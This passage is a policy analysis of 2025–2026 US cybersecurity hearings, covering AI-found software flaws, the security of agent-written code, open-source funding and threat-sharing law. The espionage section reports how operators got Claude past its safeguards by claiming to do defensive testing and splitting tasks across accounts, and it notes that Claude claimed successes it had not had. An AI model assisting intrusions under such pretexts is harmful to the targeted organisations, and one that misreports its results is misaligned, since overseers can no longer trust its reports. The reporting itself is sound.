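These numbers are less precise than they appear. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and some of those will be false alarms. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. The patched total may slightly overstate Anthropic's contribution, since VulnCheck's *Anthropic ledger* identifies several cases in which a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. Patches also protect only the users who install them.

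According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, the bottleneck is the human capacity to sort reports and to design and deploy patches. The company's models had produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws by November, so there is a large backlog that maintainers have not yet seen. Cable acknowledged that new models might eventually stop finding many more flaws, and results from Firefox and the data-transfer tool curl conflicted on this point.

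All of these flaws are in existing code, so guardrails on new code would not remove any of them. The backlog still supports Cable's recommendation, though less directly, because maintainers are already failing to clear it and any flaw that a coding agent adds today gives them more to fix.

### How much flawed code AI agents write

Cable cited BaxBench when he said that around a third of the code from the best models has security or correctness problems. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) sets models 392 tasks, each to build the server side of a web application. The researchers check whether each program works and then attack it with exploits prepared by security experts. A program must pass both stages, so one that fails to run counts as a failure, as does one that leaks passwords. Cable's phrase "security or correctness" covers both kinds of failure, but listeners could easily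 take his figure to mean that a third of all code is insecure.

He did not name the model or the date. The *BaxBench* website once put the best model's failure rate at 62 percent, so a third would be a large improvement. That is plausible given how quickly coding models have advanced. The failure rate also depends on how hard the test is. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) introduced 40 new scenarios with stricter security tests, and the strongest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, produced a correct and secure program only 36 percent of the time.

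Cable's next figure, that 13 percent of code changes made by agents contain vulnerabilities, comes from Corridor's internal data. He did not say what Corridor counts as a vulnerability or whose code it examined. Outside researchers have found rates both near this and far below it. Schreiber and Tippe, as summarised in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), found a detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of 7,703 GitHub files that programmers had attributed to AI. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that project owners had accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that 98.5 percent left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. That is a net count, so the 98.5 percent would include any change that fixed one flaw and added another. Cable's 13 percent may well be right for Corridor's customers, but it is not a safe estimate for everybody else.

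Cable also said that agents write more secure code per line than people do, but gave no source. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers some support. It found no class of flaw that was more common in agents' proposed changes than in people's, and it found passwords or keys left in the code in 0.9 percent of agents' changes, compared with 2.2 percent of people's. However, it measured flaws per proposed change rather than per line, and agents' changes may differ from people's in length and purpose.

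Even if agents are more careful than people, they could still add more flaws in total because they write so much code. Cable, citing a post on X, said that GitHub had reported a 14-fold increase between 2025 and 2026 in the code that programmers commit, or save to a shared project. As a hypothetical example, suppose programmers write a million lines in a year with one flaw in every thousand lines, adding 1,000 flaws. If they and their agents write 14 million lines the next year at half that flaw rate, they add 7,000 flaws. To keep the number at 1,000, they would have to cut the original flaw rate by about 93 percent.

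The increase in risk is probably smaller than this suggests, because people commit a lot of experimental code that they never deploy. But the arithmetic explains why Cable could praise coding agents and still expect what he called a "bugpocalypse".

### Whether guardrails work

According to Cable, Corridor's customers have 60 percent fewer vulnerabilities when the agent receives specific security information while planning the code. He published no method for this figure either. In the illustration above, a 60 percent reduction on top of the halved flaw rate would cut the 7,000 new flaws to 2,800, still almost three times the first year's number.

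He also cited *SecureForge*, a Stanford paper (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team collected ordinary coding requests that tended to produce flawed code and generated some 80,000 variations on them. They then repeatedly rewrote each model's standing instructions, keeping the versions that led to fewer flaws. This cut vulnerabilities by up to 48 percent. Without the rewritten instructions, models produced flawed code 23 percent of the time, even when the request told them to write secure code and described the weakness to avoid.

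The team had picked requests that provoke flaws, so the 23 percent is not a rate for everyday programming. They also used the same scanner to guide the rewriting and to judge the results, so part of the improvement could be in passing that scanner rather than in security. A small test in October used working exploits instead. In one run of *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 17 of 26 working programs were secure when the model had no security reminder, compared with 23 of 27 when it received the relevant requirements. The insecure share fell by more than half, which is close to Cable's figure but based on very few programs. The gain was smaller in another run, from 18 of 24 to 15 of 18.

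Security information probably helps because agents rarely look for it on their own. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) tracked what coding agents searched for in existing projects. Only 9 percent of the searches named a security concept, and the agents came across the relevant safeguard in at most about a third of runs.

The best evidence on the limits of guardrails is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which came out five months after the hearing. The researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, then asked an agent to write the missing code. Each task came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and flawed in the other. The researchers then ran the agent's code on an input known to trigger the old flaw.

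All five models wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was flawed. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91 to 42 percent. In one example, Sol copied a length check from a neighbouring file but omitted the check when that file lacked it. Telling the agents to be careful or to follow good security practice only partly narrowed the gap. The gap averaged only about 8 points with separate web applications, where an agent did not need to read neighbouring code.

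A federal rule that contractors could satisfy by adding a security reminder to their prompts would therefore do little to prevent flaws in old C code. Checking the finished code looks more promising. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70 percent of the time. The agents were asked only about flawed code, so the test did not measure how often they would raise false alarms.

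### Prevention and faster patching

Google's Sandra Joyce addressed the same surge in flaws but put more weight on dealing with them quickly. Her automated defence has four steps: *prepare*, *scan and prioritise*, *remediate* and *monitor*. Simulated attacks in the preparation step reduce later work because flaws that no outsider can reach get lower priority. An agent such as Google's CodeMender then supplies the patches. Monitoring is still needed because scanning code in advance cannot stop an attack already under way.

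Prevention and patching compete for the same engineers and money. A company that spends the year rewriting a component in Rust has fewer people to patch the rest, but if it only patches, it will face the same kinds of flaws next year. Which should come first depends on the software. An operator that mostly runs other companies' products, such as a small water utility, gains almost nothing directly from guardrails on coding agents and needs patches and monitoring now. For a software maker whose agents produce thousands of lines a day, prevention is likely the better investment. Cable made a similar distinction under questioning. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes him as tracing many of the weaknesses in local government to the products it buys, and saying that the makers should use frontier models to secure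 those products.

Repairing old code and preventing flaws in new code also depend on each other. CodeMender's patches are themselves new code written by an AI agent, so they need guardrails like any other. A stronger reason is that agents copy old flaws into new code, as Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich found, so a flaw that nobody repairs can multiply. Patching old code therefore helps prevent new flaws. When scans keep finding one class of flaw, developers can also tell which guardrail to add.

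Cable also wanted old code rewritten in memory-safe languages. He argued that frontier models can now do this in a few weeks for thousands of dollars, when it used to take years and cost millions. He pointed to TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that aims to translate C into Rust automatically, and asked for public money to do such work on open-source software. If he is even roughly right about the cost, rewriting could remove many flaws at once and shorten the queue of flaws for maintainers to fix. But maintainers would still have to review the rewritten code, and Anthropic found that their time is scarce.

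### Federal rules on the software agencies buy

The White House had withdrawn the closest existing requirement four months before Cable asked for a new one. A September 2022 memorandum had required federal agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices from a NIST framework. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, a standard form for these statements was approved in March 2024.

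On 23 January 2026, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), cancelled that memorandum and a companion to it. He called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and said it had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Each agency now decides for itself what assurance to ask for. It can still use the form or ask for a list of a product's components, but it doesn't have to do either. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expected the change to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to several agencies.

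Not everyone in the industry had found the form a burden. Steve Lipner, who runs the software security association SAFECode, wrote that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. He mainly complained that the form covered only some of NIST's practices (Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*). Vought's criticism still had some merit, because a signed statement about how a company works is weak evidence that its product is safe.

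The requirement was also easy to cancel. The Biden administration had planned to write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, but the Trump administration dropped that plan before withdrawing the memoranda, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Repealing a regulation normally takes a public process, but the requirement never became one, so Vought could cancel it with a four-paragraph memorandum.

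CISA's secure-by-design pledge, launched in May 2024, comes closer to Cable's idea in substance. Companies that signed it promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including reducing whole classes of vulnerability across their products. But the pledge is voluntary, so a company that signs it and does nothing breaks no rule.

No government-wide rule appears to require guardrails on AI-written code. The executive order of 2 June gives agencies tasks in defence, testing and hiring, but none that governs how contractors use coding agents. The law firm Pillsbury treated Cable's recommendation as a future possibility, telling clients after the hearing that the security of AI coding "may become a procurement and contractor issue".

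Any agency could act on the recommendation now, since Vought's memorandum leaves it free to require guardrails in its own contracts. A government-wide requirement would take a new OMB memorandum, a change to the purchasing rules or a statute. If that requirement relied on contractors to declare that they had guardrails, it would be open to Vought's objection to the old form. An agency could avoid much of that objection by scanning and attacking the code a contractor delivers, as BaxBench does, and paying only for code that passes.

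## Public money and staff for open-source software security

An agency can refuse to pay a contractor whose code fails a security test, but it usually has no contract with the people who write *open-source software*, whose source code anyone may read, use and change. It may never have heard of them. At the June 2026 hearing, Cable therefore made a separate request for Congress to spend billions of dollars on open-source security. He called such software a public good that underpins every software service, including those of the federal government and critical infrastructure, and he expected attackers with frontier models to hit it hardest.

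### Who pays for the code

The economics are easiest to see in curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and medical devices. On 5 November 2026, the project received an automated email from Anthropic reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he passed the reports on over several days to soften the impact on his fellow maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code and fix what breaks.

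No law required the maintainers to fix anything. As Stenberg points out, an open-source project typically gives no guarantees. A few people in the project sell support for curl, and their contracts oblige them to provide secure releases, but only to those customers. Curl's licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose without paying, and most users never tell Stenberg they use it. A carmaker that paid for a security review of curl would bear the whole cost while its competitors got the same safer code for nothing, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

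Stenberg worked on curl as a hobby for 23 years and has worked on it full time since 2019, first with backing from the software company wolfSSL and now with money from sponsors, donors and support customers. In *The pressure* (2026), he admitted he was jealous of projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then got the money to hire full-time engineers. For example, large technology companies began paying for developers to work on OpenSSL, an encryption library, after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014.

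Attackers can exploit a shortage of maintainers, as the XZ Utils compromise of 2024 showed. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux, and Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts complained of slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Collin made Tan a co-maintainer. Tan then hid a backdoor in the code that would have let whoever controlled it run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux, but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

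### The non-profit and the bill

Cable asked Congress to "establish and fund a multi-billion-dollar non-profit initiative" for critical open-source components. He did not specify the exact amount, the number of years it would cover, or who would decide which components were critical.

The non-profit would carry out large-scale refactoring for security, which means restructuring code without changing what it does so that a whole type of flaw becomes harder to introduce. Mozilla made such a change to its Firefox browser. Outside researchers had found several ways to break out of Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process that handles web pages, by tampering with the basic objects from which others in the program inherit their properties. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that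 when engineers later set AI models to attack the browser, they found many attempts at the same route in the logs, and the lock had stopped them.

Cable's non-profit would also pay for ordinary maintenance and, when necessary, encourage or sponsor a *fork*, a copy of a project that other people develop separately. Open-source licences allow this without the original maintainers' consent, so others could repair a component whose maintainers have disappeared or refuse to make important fixes. Everyone who relies on the original would still have to switch to the copy, which is slow when a library is used in thousands of products.

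The last job he gave the non-profit was to help find new maintainers for key projects. It would need to be careful, because Jia Tan looked like exactly the volunteer Collin needed. The non-profit could check identities and past work, which a lone maintainer would struggle to do, but it still takes months or years to build trust in someone's judgment about a particular codebase.

Cable also urged the committee to pass the Securing Open Source Software Act, a bill from an earlier Congress. It would direct CISA to write a risk framework, a method for judging how risky it is to depend on a given component. CISA would use the framework to evaluate how federal agencies use open-source code and would study whether operators of critical infrastructure could adopt it voluntarily, according to Security Magazine's *Open source software security act introduced* (2022). Executive Gov adds that CISA would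 assemble a team of experts to work with the people who write the software. These tasks would help the government choose its components and learn of problems sooner, but none of them involves paying maintainers, so projects like curl would have no more people working on them than before.

### What the models found in Firefox and curl

Cable gave Congress two examples, Firefox and curl, that point in opposite directions on whether new models will keep finding more flaws. Mozilla reported 22 fixes to Firefox after a scan with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then 271 after one with Mythos Preview, in an announcement reproduced in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl, as Stenberg (2026) stressed in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

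Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws as high severity, meaning that an attacker could trigger them through normal use, such as a visit to a web page. Mozilla doesn't usually build a working attack to confirm such a rating, and in most cases an attacker would need to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

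The jump from 22 to 271 is a poor measure of the difference between the two models, because after the first scan Mozilla built its own harness, which writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and drops those it cannot reproduce. Its engineers credit better harnesses as well as better models, and they found many flaws with Opus 4.6 once they had the harness. They also said they had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported. But a team could now find more bugs in a few weeks.

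The curl example was out of date soon after the hearing, when a release fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low, including one that had been in the code for 25 years (SecurityWeek, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*). Another 22 fixes were due in the release of 14 October (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in the year (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026), but by November his team had confirmed 81. Other people using other tools found most of these. Engineers at one security company, Aisle, found 35 published curl flaws over roughly the past year. A single scan by a strong model is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

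One of the October flaws was among the worst in curl for a long time. Curl kept a reference to memory it had already freed. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, in rare conditions, run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though a crash was far more likely. An Anthropic researcher found the flaw with the company's scanner for open-source projects, and Stenberg's team brought the release forward by two weeks to deliver the fix.

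Such finds are now the exception in curl. Of the 45 vulnerabilities the same scanner reported in November, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. In a heavily checked project, serious flaws may become scarce well before reports do, and the maintainers still have to read the reports.

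### Money and maintainers' time

Curl was getting more than one security report a day by late May 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. In *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026, sent the day after Cable testified, Stenberg said he had apologised to the project because security reports had kept him from merging more of the changes waiting for review. He had also used the social network Mastodon to ask other projects about their experience, and more than twenty confirmed the rise (*Daniel's week*, 11 April 2026). He called the poll totally unscientific, but its result fits what Mozilla says about outside reports.

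Maintainers used to complain that AI tools sent them invented flaws. Stenberg says that those reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that accurate ones are harder to deal with. A maintainer can close a false report quickly but has to judge how severe a real flaw is and usually fix it. Models also find flaws that occur only with combinations of settings that no real program would use. The curl team can't just ignore minor flaws, because CVE rules let someone else appeal and get the flaw a number anyway.

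On 26 October the project changed its rules and began handling reports of low and medium severity in public, because it was short of staff and wanted more people to help. "We aim to not drown," Stenberg wrote. The change makes the software slightly less safe for its users, since attackers have longer to exploit those flaws. Stenberg acknowledged this and saw no way to avoid it.

Mozilla coped with a much larger wave of reports. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. The work still took long days, but Mozilla had paid staff who knew the code. The contrast supports Cable's argument, since funding can pay for staff time.

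Money can't provide more maintainers immediately. If the non-profit had $1 billion a year and a full-time maintainer cost $250,000, it could pay 4,000 people, or about six for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic had disclosed flaws by November. Most small projects could not train and vet six strangers in a year, especially while their one experienced maintainer was answering security reports. Paying people who already do the work in their evenings would probably bring the quickest gain, since they need neither training nor vetting. That would cost far less than $1 billion at first, so a fund that started smaller and grew would waste less.

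An American fund could also have difficulty paying the right people. Curl is not a legal entity and belongs to no foundation, which Stenberg, who lives in Sweden, considers an excellent position. The fund would have to pay him or a company he works with, and it might have to persuade Congress to send money abroad. A non-profit could arrange such payments more easily than a federal agency, which is a reason to prefer Cable's design to simply enlarging CISA.

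### Rewriting curl in Rust

Maintainers may like large-scale rewriting less than any other part of Cable's plan. Two groups tested something close to it in the autumn of 2026, when AI-written versions of curl in Rust, a memory-safe language, appeared online. One group said it had spent $8,600, and its agents took a little over three weeks. In this case, the results matched Cable's estimate to Congress that such work now costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

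Stenberg answered that writing code once was never the hard part. While the agents translated 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, his team merged over 300 changes, about 200 of them bug fixes, and the Rust copy has none of those changes. The agents also had thousands of tests and very thorough documentation to work from. Neglected libraries would need the rewrite more, but they often have neither.

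Stenberg also doubts the security benefit. Only 14 of curl's 81 confirmed flaws in 2026, about 17 percent, were mistakes that a language like Rust would most likely have prevented. He has an interest in defending his own code, but he publishes an advisory for each flaw that says whether it was that kind of mistake, so others can check his count. Memory errors make up about two thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's public list, which covers many projects. Rewriting would help some components much more than others, so the non-profit would have to look at each project's record before choosing.

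Cable's plan pays for maintenance as well as rewriting, which partly answers Stenberg's objection, because a new version with a permanent team could keep up with the original. But over the years the team's salaries would cost far more than the translation, and the same money might do more good if it went to the existing team. Curl's response to the October flaw suggests a middle course. For some years the maintainers have been replacing internal references to memory with identifiers that the program looks up each time, which is a little slower but prevents many errors of this kind. People who know the code can do this security refactoring piece by piece.

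### What companies already give

Companies help open-source projects, mostly with tools. Royal Hansen told the House in December 2025 that Google's CodeMender was speeding up patches across open-source software, and predicted that it would be the most significant security advance in many years (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). He did not ask for public money for open-source projects in his written statement. Anthropic scans projects for free if their maintainers sign up.

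However, a free scan creates more work for the recipient, and suggested patches have not eliminated that work. Stenberg found that some patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Aisle's help was more useful to him. Its engineers reported flaws in detail and wrote several dozen of the changes to curl's code, and he has nothing but praise for them.

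Aisle chose curl, though, which is famous and has sponsors, paying customers and a full-time lead developer. By the autumn its maintainers were still overwhelmed. Stenberg believes too many other projects depend on a single maintainer. If present funding is too little for curl, it is unlikely to be enough for them.

### The bill's history and CISA's work in 2026

In late 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, that let attackers run commands remotely on federal and infrastructure systems. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, held a hearing on the flaw, which led them to introduce the Securing Open Source Software Act in September 2022. The Senate Homeland Security committee approved the bill, as Defense Daily's *Senate Homeland Security Panel Approves Cyber And Border Security Bills* reported, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.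 A House version, the *Securing Open Source Software Act of 2023*, followed in May 2023 and also lapsed. There is no clear sign that anyone has reintroduced the bill in the 119th Congress, or that a bill to create Cable's non-profit exists.

Open-source projects could benefit from the clearinghouse in the executive order of 2 June 2026. But the grant money sought under the order is meant for people who build AI that *detects* vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers already receive more vulnerability reports than they can handle.

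CISA has already done part of what the Act would require. On 30 July it published a guide for civilian agencies (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). The guide tells agencies to judge whether a project is trustworthy before they approve it and to keep a record of the open-source components they use (Paubox, 2026, *cisa releases open source security guidance for federal agencies*). It also covers open-weight AI models and advises agencies on what to do when a flaw has no patch. Agencies that follow the guide will know sooner that they depend on a struggling project, but it gives them no money to help that project.

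The Act's team of experts would be harder to create by memo. CISA lost about a third of its roughly 3,300 employees in 2025, and the House Democrats who promise to reverse such cuts do not take control until January 2027. A new statutory duty would not restore those jobs unless Congress also funded them.

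## Legal protection for sharing threat information

If a company finds an intruder in its network and shares the details with competitors or the government, a customer may sue over the data it passed on, someone may accuse it of colluding with rivals, and a journalist may obtain the file through a public-records request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes most of these risks, but Congress let it expire in September 2025 and has since renewed it only for months at a time. Long-term renewal came up at the hearing of 17 December 2025, which followed Anthropic's disclosure that spies had used its model Claude.

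### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. His testimony, printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's hearing record, gives Anthropic's account of the campaign. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to break into computer systems, and it concluded with high confidence that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, which Graham described as foreign governments and global companies. Most attempts failed, but a handful succeeded.

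Human operators picked the targets, and their software had Claude survey several at once, look for weak points with ordinary security tools, and try to exploit any it found. When Claude got in, it searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote a report for the operators. Graham estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tasks, roughly the work of a ten-person team under one manager. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing and spread the work over many accounts so that each piece looked harmless.

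One of Anthropic's automated detection systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also collected *technical indicators*, traces of an attack that others can look for in their own systems. It took steps to share these with partners, including rival AI developers with which it already had threat-sharing agreements.

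Anthropic published a report on the campaign in November. Some security researchers were sceptical because the public version contained no technical indicators, so they could not check the attribution or search for the same intruders. The evidence Graham gave Congress was circumstantial. He cited the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and working hours that fit around Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own preliminary estimate, and it counts tasks without weighting them by difficulty.

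Graham's written statement described the campaign more cautiously than some members did. Claude often invented passwords or claimed successes it had not had, so the operators had to check its results. They also had to approve the step from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final decision on what to take. Graham said that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, and Michael Coates, the security investor on the panel, agreed. Representative Brecheen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction". Representative Magaziner called this the first known AI-powered attack "against our country", although Graham had not said how many of the targets were American.

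Anthropic stood to gain from attention to the threat, since Graham used the same testimony to argue for chip export controls. But the company also admitted that attackers had fooled its product for up to two weeks, and it is unlikely to have invented something so embarrassing.

### What the December witnesses asked for

Graham asked for "robust threat intelligence sharing", as well as government testing of models and more help for defenders. He wanted stronger channels between AI developers and the government, like those that already serve critical infrastructure. Under questioning, he added that developers should be able to pass on warnings before an attack happens, including about what their models are becoming able to do. Representative Dale Strong of Alabama asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA should do first if resources were limited. Graham and Coates both named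 information sharing first, while Royal Hansen of Google chose modernising old systems.

After the hearing, Representative Walkinshaw sent Graham a written question about quantum computing. In his answer, Graham also repeated the request more firmly, writing that Congress "should establish formal channels" modelled on the existing ones for critical infrastructure. Hansen and Coates did not return to sharing threat information in their written answers, which dealt with cloud and quantum computing.

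Representative Shri Thanedar of Michigan, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, wanted Congress to renew the 2015 act for ten years, and he asked all the witnesses how important a long-term renewal was. Coates called it critical, because attackers keep changing their methods and companies do not need to compete on defence. Hansen was "very supportive" and also asked for more attention to *information sharing and analysis centres*, or ISACs, through which companies in one sector, such as health care or energy, exchange warnings. He expected AI to operate more at the human level than at the technical one, so warnings would have to make sense to people who run hospitals or power stations.

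Graham did not answer Thanedar's question, and he never mentioned the act. Renewal alone would not give him what he wanted, because the act makes it safer to send a warning, but someone in the government still has to receive it, understand it and tell others. When Strong asked what CISA and its parent department could see of the misuse of AI tools, Graham did not know. He also could not tell Brecheen which part of the department deserved thanks for working with Anthropic. He runs a research team and may not handle those contacts. Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in his statement that during that autumn's government shutdown the administration had illegally tried to fire the CISA staff who do such work.

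### What the act protects

The act covers two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* describes an attack or the weakness it exploits, such as an internet address used to control malicious software, or an unpatched flaw. A *defensive measure* detects or blocks an attack, such as a firewall rule that blocks certain traffic. Companies may share both with one another and with federal, state, local and tribal governments. Sharing is voluntary, unlike the incident reporting required by CIRCIA, a 2022 law.

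Suppose a bank finds malicious software on its network and sends the attacker's internet address to CISA and three rival banks. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields the bank from antitrust liability for sharing the address with its rivals. Customers cannot hold the bank liable for monitoring its own systems or for disclosing personal information that relates to the threat. The shared information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and the bank does not give up legal privilege or trade-secret protection by sharing it.

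The act also overrides conflicting state law. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls this critical to companies that fear expensive lawsuits, since a national company would otherwise have to consider the law of every state in which it has customers. But the protections are conditional. If the bank sent CISA its whole customer database along with the address, it could not count on the act's protection.

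### The privacy objection

Critics of the act have long worried that immunity from lawsuits gives companies less reason to be careful with other people's data. Records of an attack can contain names, email addresses and the text of messages. Someone whose messages end up with a federal agency may never find out, because the public-records exemption also covers those messages.

Supporters reply that the act has its own privacy rules. A company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, and agencies may use what they receive only for limited purposes. Perkins Coie summarises these as cybersecurity purposes, although the statute also lets agencies use the information against some serious crimes and threats to life. Much of what companies share, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, does not identify any customer.

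This works well for traditional network data but less well for AI developers. Much of their evidence of misuse is what users type, and a conversation about breaking into a server may come from a spy or from a student of computer security. A developer that shares the conversation may reveal a good deal about an innocent person. The removal rule is also weak here because it depends on what the company knows, so a developer that does not look closely can send more than it needs to and still comply.

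The objection carries more weight with people who distrust the recipients. In her statement for the December hearing, Representative Ramirez accused the Department of Homeland Security of keeping Chicago police records in breach of rules against domestic spying, and of using AI to review social media posts. She did not mention the 2015 act, but CISA belongs to that department. Congress could address some of this concern by narrowing the permitted uses when it renews the act. The February 2026 extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

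### Sharing among AI developers

Chris Meserole told the June 2026 hearing that all six AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined a voluntary agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. For example, a member that finds a way to make its model ignore safeguards can warn the other five to test theirs. The agreement also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Members share this information privately, though the forum publishes some general information on its website.

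Meserole wanted policymakers to build on existing channels. These include the forum's agreement, the ISACs and the voluntary arrangements that many developers have with the government, including those with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Graham's formal channels need not conflict with this, since Congress could have an existing body run them. But the forum's agreement covers only its members, and an attacker whom Anthropic bans can move to a developer outside the group. A government-run channel could include such developers too.

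Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to tell each other. The 2015 act settles the antitrust question for cyber threats, but the forum's agreement covers more than cyber threats. A model's improved ability to help someone make a pathogen is probably not a cyber threat indicator, so the act may not protect six competitors who discuss it. The antitrust risk would grow if they then agreed not to release such a model. Export controls matter because giving restricted technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States, and AI companies recruit worldwide.

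He also wanted clarity about when information a company volunteers to an agency might become public. Agencies could answer many of these questions without a new statute, but their guidance would offer weaker protection than the act because a later administration could withdraw it and a private company could still bring an antitrust suit.

Meserole also said that channels should put useful signals before volume, so that important warnings are not lost among routine ones. But when Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana asked Graham whether sharing was happening at a comfortable rate, Graham replied that it "should always happen faster and more". Curl's experience with accurate but minor reports supports Meserole's view. CISA, which has lost a third of its staff, will get more from a few checked warnings than from thousands of unchecked ones. Checking takes time, though, and an attacker who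 uses AI may need only hours, so a developer will sometimes have to send a warning before it is sure.

### Gold Eagle

The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws, now named Gold Eagle. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), several industry associations described it as pairing companies and infrastructure operators with government agencies "to rapidly detect and patch vulnerabilities". Gold Eagle is meant to deal with flaws, ideally before any attacker has used them, whereas an ISAC mostly warns its members about attackers.

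According to the same letter, the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the protections of the 2015 act and would be fundamentally at risk without them. The associations were lobbying for an extension, so they had an incentive to stress this connection, but it makes legal sense. An unpatched flaw counts as a cyber threat indicator, and a company that reports one in its own product gives competitors and officials evidence that customers could use against it in court. The president cannot protect the company from such a lawsuit by executive order, so a voluntary clearinghouse has to rely on protections Congress has already enacted. If those lapsed, Gold Eagle could stay open, but lawyers would probably advise companies to share less with it.

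### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the act a ten-year life in 2015. It has lapsed twice since that ran out.

| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The act lapses at the start of a government shutdown | |
| 12 November 2025 | The law that reopens the government restores it | 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | The act lapses again | |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a spending law that renews it, with effect back to the first lapse | 30 September 2026 |
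| 2 September 2026 | Trump signs a temporary funding law that extends it | 11 December 2026 |

Thanedar asked for a ten-year renewal during the first extension, when the act had six weeks left. Congress has since extended it twice, by about ten months in total. Each extension was part of a law to fund the government, so the act now expires when that funding does. The Senate approved the latest one by 90 votes to 6, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026). The House followed by 370 to 48, according to Infobae's *El Congreso tiene hasta el 11 de diciembre para evitar que E-Verify* (2026). Those margins show how few members wanted a shutdown before the midterm elections, but they are weak evidence of support for the act itself.

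The first lapse seems to have done limited damage to sharing, as Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) noted. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Claude campaign does not contradict this, because most of Anthropic's warnings probably went out before the act expired. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and responded over the next ten days.

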